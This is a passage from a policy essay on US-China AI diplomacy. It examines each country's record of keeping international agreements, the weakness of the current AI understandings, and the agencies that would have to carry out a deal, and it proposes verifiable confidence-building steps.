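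Chinese hacking of American companies did fall, but the security company FireEye reported in 2016 that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American threats of sanctions may explain more of the decline than the agreement does. By November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreed limits. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from companies around the world on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, an accusation China denied. By then the dialogue between ministers had lapsed.

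China's record on weapons agreements is mixed. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. It signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 and has not announced a test since, although neither China nor the United States has ratified it. In the early 1990s China promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports, but in 1993 the United States imposed sanctions after concluding that China had sent missile technology to Pakistan anyway. China later tightened its export laws.

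China has more often kept promises that outsiders could check. In 2018 Xi told Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs, and the government did so the following May. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply. Traffickers then switched to exporting the ingredients, which the promise did not cover, and Mexican gangs used them to make the drug.

China's habit of cutting off contact may matter most for an incident channel. China cancelled several military talks after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Its defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI incident during a crisis over Taiwan would be among the most dangerous, and judging by this record,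 Chinese officials would be least likely to answer then.

### America's record

The United States usually breaks its commitments openly. It gave notice before leaving the ABM and INF treaties. Its departure from the nuclear agreement with Iran is more worrying for a negotiating partner, because international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when Trump withdrew and restored sanctions in 2018. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left it under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump.

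An open withdrawal does less harm than a secret breach, because the other side knows about it and can respond. But China is behind in AI, so if it kept to a joint pause for two years and an American president then resumed development, a few months' warning would not be enough for China to catch up. China would also have opened its data centres to inspectors during the pause.

The Iran and Paris agreements were easy to leave because the Senate had never approved them as treaties. The understandings on AI are even weaker, because a summit statement does not bind later presidents and a remark in a television interview hardly binds even the current one. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

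Trump's position is also uncertain. He agreed to the incident channel and said that guardrails were needed, but at the same summit he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, as Euronews reported. In June, his administration acted quickly to restrain an American company by forcing Mythos and Fable off the market, but much of its system for reviewing frontier models is secret, so Chinese officials can't rely on those rules.

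Congress could make American promises more durable. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. A law requiring audits or safety tests would partly meet China's demand for rules that bind American companies. The new Congress might also write chip controls into law, which would make it harder for any president to trade them away.

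### Who could carry out a deal

A president who meant to keep a promise on AI would still need agencies able to carry it out. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test models are not the ones with authority.

On the American side, Bessent leads the talks, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and Bessent's staff is small. CAISI has the most expertise in testing models but can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency also want a leading role. The Energy Department is the only one of these agencies that has regularly run classified tests of frontier models, and it has checked Anthropic's models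 for nuclear dangers since April 2024.

These divisions have already affected the talks. Bessent announced an emergency channel that Rubio called a concept. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick differed over chip restrictions, though Bessent later played down the disagreement. The understanding on military decisions is the clearest case, because the Treasury secretary announced it but the armed forces would have to carry it out.

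Chinese officials have the same problem, though it is less visible. When reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the channel and the date of the dialogue, its spokespeople told them to ask "the competent department", without naming it. The trade negotiators who agreed to the channel do not supervise AI developers or the army. China's system does have an advantage in that Xi can overrule any ministry and doesn't face an election.

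### Promises too vague to break

Neither government has visibly broken a promise about AI, but this is weak evidence of good faith because the promises require so little and a breach would be hard to detect.

China has been willing to discuss AI safety while competing with the United States, contrary to the claim that it refuses to. Chinese negotiators attended the New York talks twelve days after the American accusations of distillation. Chinese diplomats had complained about chip controls in Geneva, but China agreed to the channel even though Greer kept the controls off the agenda. By Sheehan's test of whether Chinese officials want safety or only chips, this is somewhat encouraging so far, but the Americans have not yet asked China to give up much.

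Chip sales are a poor test of whether either government is sincere about AI safety. Fudan University calls them the most practical and easily checked test of both sides' sincerity, and they are easy to check. But an American government that sincerely feared losing control of AI could still refuse to sell chips, and a Chinese government that wanted chips might have no interest in safety.

A better test would be a promise that is slightly painful to keep and that the other government can see being kept. The United States could tell China about the next escaped model before the press did. China could order a company to keep a dangerous model's weights private, even though this would somewhat weaken its position in the world market. Either step would take days or weeks, need no treaty, and give the other government better evidence than a statement.
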